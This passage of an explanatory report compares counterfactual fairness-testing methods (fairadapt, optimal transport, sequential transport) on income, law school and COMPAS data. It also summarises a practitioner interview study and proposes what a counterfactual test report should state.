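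Comparing the generated men with the real men gives a rough check. In this sample, 8% of women and 30% of men have high incomes, and a logistic regression that receives sex as an input should give average scores close to these shares. If the generated men closely resembled the real ones, replacing the women with them would therefore raise the women's average score by about 0.22. Fairadapt comes closest to this increase, while optimal transport gives a smaller one and sequential transport a larger one. The classifier also accepts the men generated by sequential transport more often than it accepts real men, so these generated men probably look better qualified than the real men in the sample.

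Part of the disagreement comes from how the chapter applied the methods. Its causal graph has no arrow from sex to age or country of birth, so fairadapt leaves both unchanged, while the other two methods change them. If the men in the sample are older than the women, some of the change in score under those two methods is an effect of age. The optimal transport code treats a year of age, a year of education and an hour of work as equal distances, and it averages the numeric fields of the men matched to each woman. Fernandes Machado and colleagues themselves describe the reconstruction of categories such as occupation as "not perfect". Another team using the same methods with different settings could well get different numbers.

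The three methods gave nearly the same result on the law school data, which had only two fields to adjust, but their results on the COMPAS data differ even in direction. For a classifier that receives race as an input, changing race from non-white to white lowers the average predicted risk of reoffending by 7 percentage points with optimal transport and by 2 with fairadapt, but raises it by 2 with sequential transport.

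The methods can also give different results for the same person. Fernandes Machado and colleagues describe an invented person who scores 62.2%. The plain flip raises the score to 81.8%, optimal transport to 90.4% and sequential transport to 92.5%. With a threshold of 85%, both transport methods change the decision from refusal to acceptance, but the flip does not. With a threshold of 91%, only sequential transport changes it.

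In this case, the researchers knew how the data were generated. Two fields are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one group and from 1 to 2 in the other, and the person has 0.5 in both. Keeping the person's rank means moving each field to 1.5, which gives a score of 92.4%. Optimal transport gave a slightly different result, probably because the sample had only 500 people.

The same scoring formula conflicts with one figure in the earlier example of a person who starts at 18.2%. By the formula, the plain flip should raise that score by 19.5 percentage points, but the published breakdown shows it falling by 10.7, so one of the two must be wrong.

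### What practitioners said about realistic test cases

Companies seem some way from comparing methods like these. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people at a large South American software company in mid-2024. The interviewees worked on four projects: sign-language translation, models for the energy industry, language models in education, and facial recognition. Nine were data scientists and only four were testers.

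The interviewees' main difficulty was getting enough varied data. One said that bias can occur "when data does not reflect reality", and that a lack of data on underrepresented groups made it hard to test how well the model worked for them. To fill the gaps, some made synthetic images by changing the lighting or adding noise. One team altered people's shirts, positions and the characteristics of their hands. Another used generative adversarial networks to create images of people with characteristics missing from the original dataset.

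This last practice is hard to check because the plausibility checks above compare generated records with real ones, so they are weakest for the kinds of people missing from the real data. A generator trained on those data also has little information about such people to learn from.

Interviewees also complained of missing tools, unclear metrics and pressure to deliver quickly. One described metrics that made a model look better than it was. De Souza Santos and colleagues warn, based on earlier research rather than the interviews, that changing a sensitive attribute can produce unrealistic tests and false positives. The study covers a single company, and none of its projects sorted loan or job applicants, so it is weak evidence about how banks or employers test their classifiers. Still, a team with little time is unlikely to work out which assumptions a counterfactual method depends on.

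### What a test report should state

A reader can judge a counterfactual test only if the report gives the choices behind it. The examples in this table describe an invented test of a bank's classifier on 1,000 women.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Which fields may change, which stay fixed, and why | Marital status and hours may change; age and years of service stay fixed |
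| Method | Software, settings, and the causal graph or cost | Optimal transport, with each field divided by its standard deviation |
| Assumption about individuals | How the method links a person to a counterpart | The squared differences within pairs are as small as possible |
| Rejected records | The share of counterparts that fail the plausibility check, and the share of real records that fail it | 17% of counterparts, 4% of real men |
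| Noise baseline | How often decisions change when sex can't be the reason | 5% |
| Results | The share of changed decisions under each method | Flip 2%, optimal transport 9%, fairadapt 12% |

The share of rejected records matters because the test leaves out the people whose counterparts were rejected. In the example, the tester rejects 170 counterparts, and the decision changes for 75 of the remaining 830 women, or 9%. The rate for all 1,000 women would be 7.5% if the decision changed for none of the other 170, and 24.5% if it changed for all of them. The report should also describe the women whose counterparts were rejected. If most of them were married, the 9% mainly describes unmarried women.

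To measure the noise, the tester can split the women at random into two halves and run the method from one half to the other, as if they were different groups. Both halves are women, so sex can't explain any decision that changes. In the example, 5% of decisions change in this run, compared with 9% in the real test. Methods that draw categories at random, as sequential transport does for marital status, also need several runs with different random draws.

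Testers who use more than one method should report how much the results overlap. Each of two methods could identify 90 women whose decision changes, with only 30 women identified by both. The overall rates would be identical, but most of the individual findings would depend on the choice of method. A tester could investigate those 30 cases first.

Fairadapt, optimal transport and sequential transport all preserve people's ranks in some form, so agreement among them is no evidence that ranks stay the same. Reporting all three varies the causal graph and the transport cost function, but hardly varies the assumption about ranks. For a field that strongly affects the decision, the report can add the range consistent with the group shares, such as the 20% to 80% for evening work.
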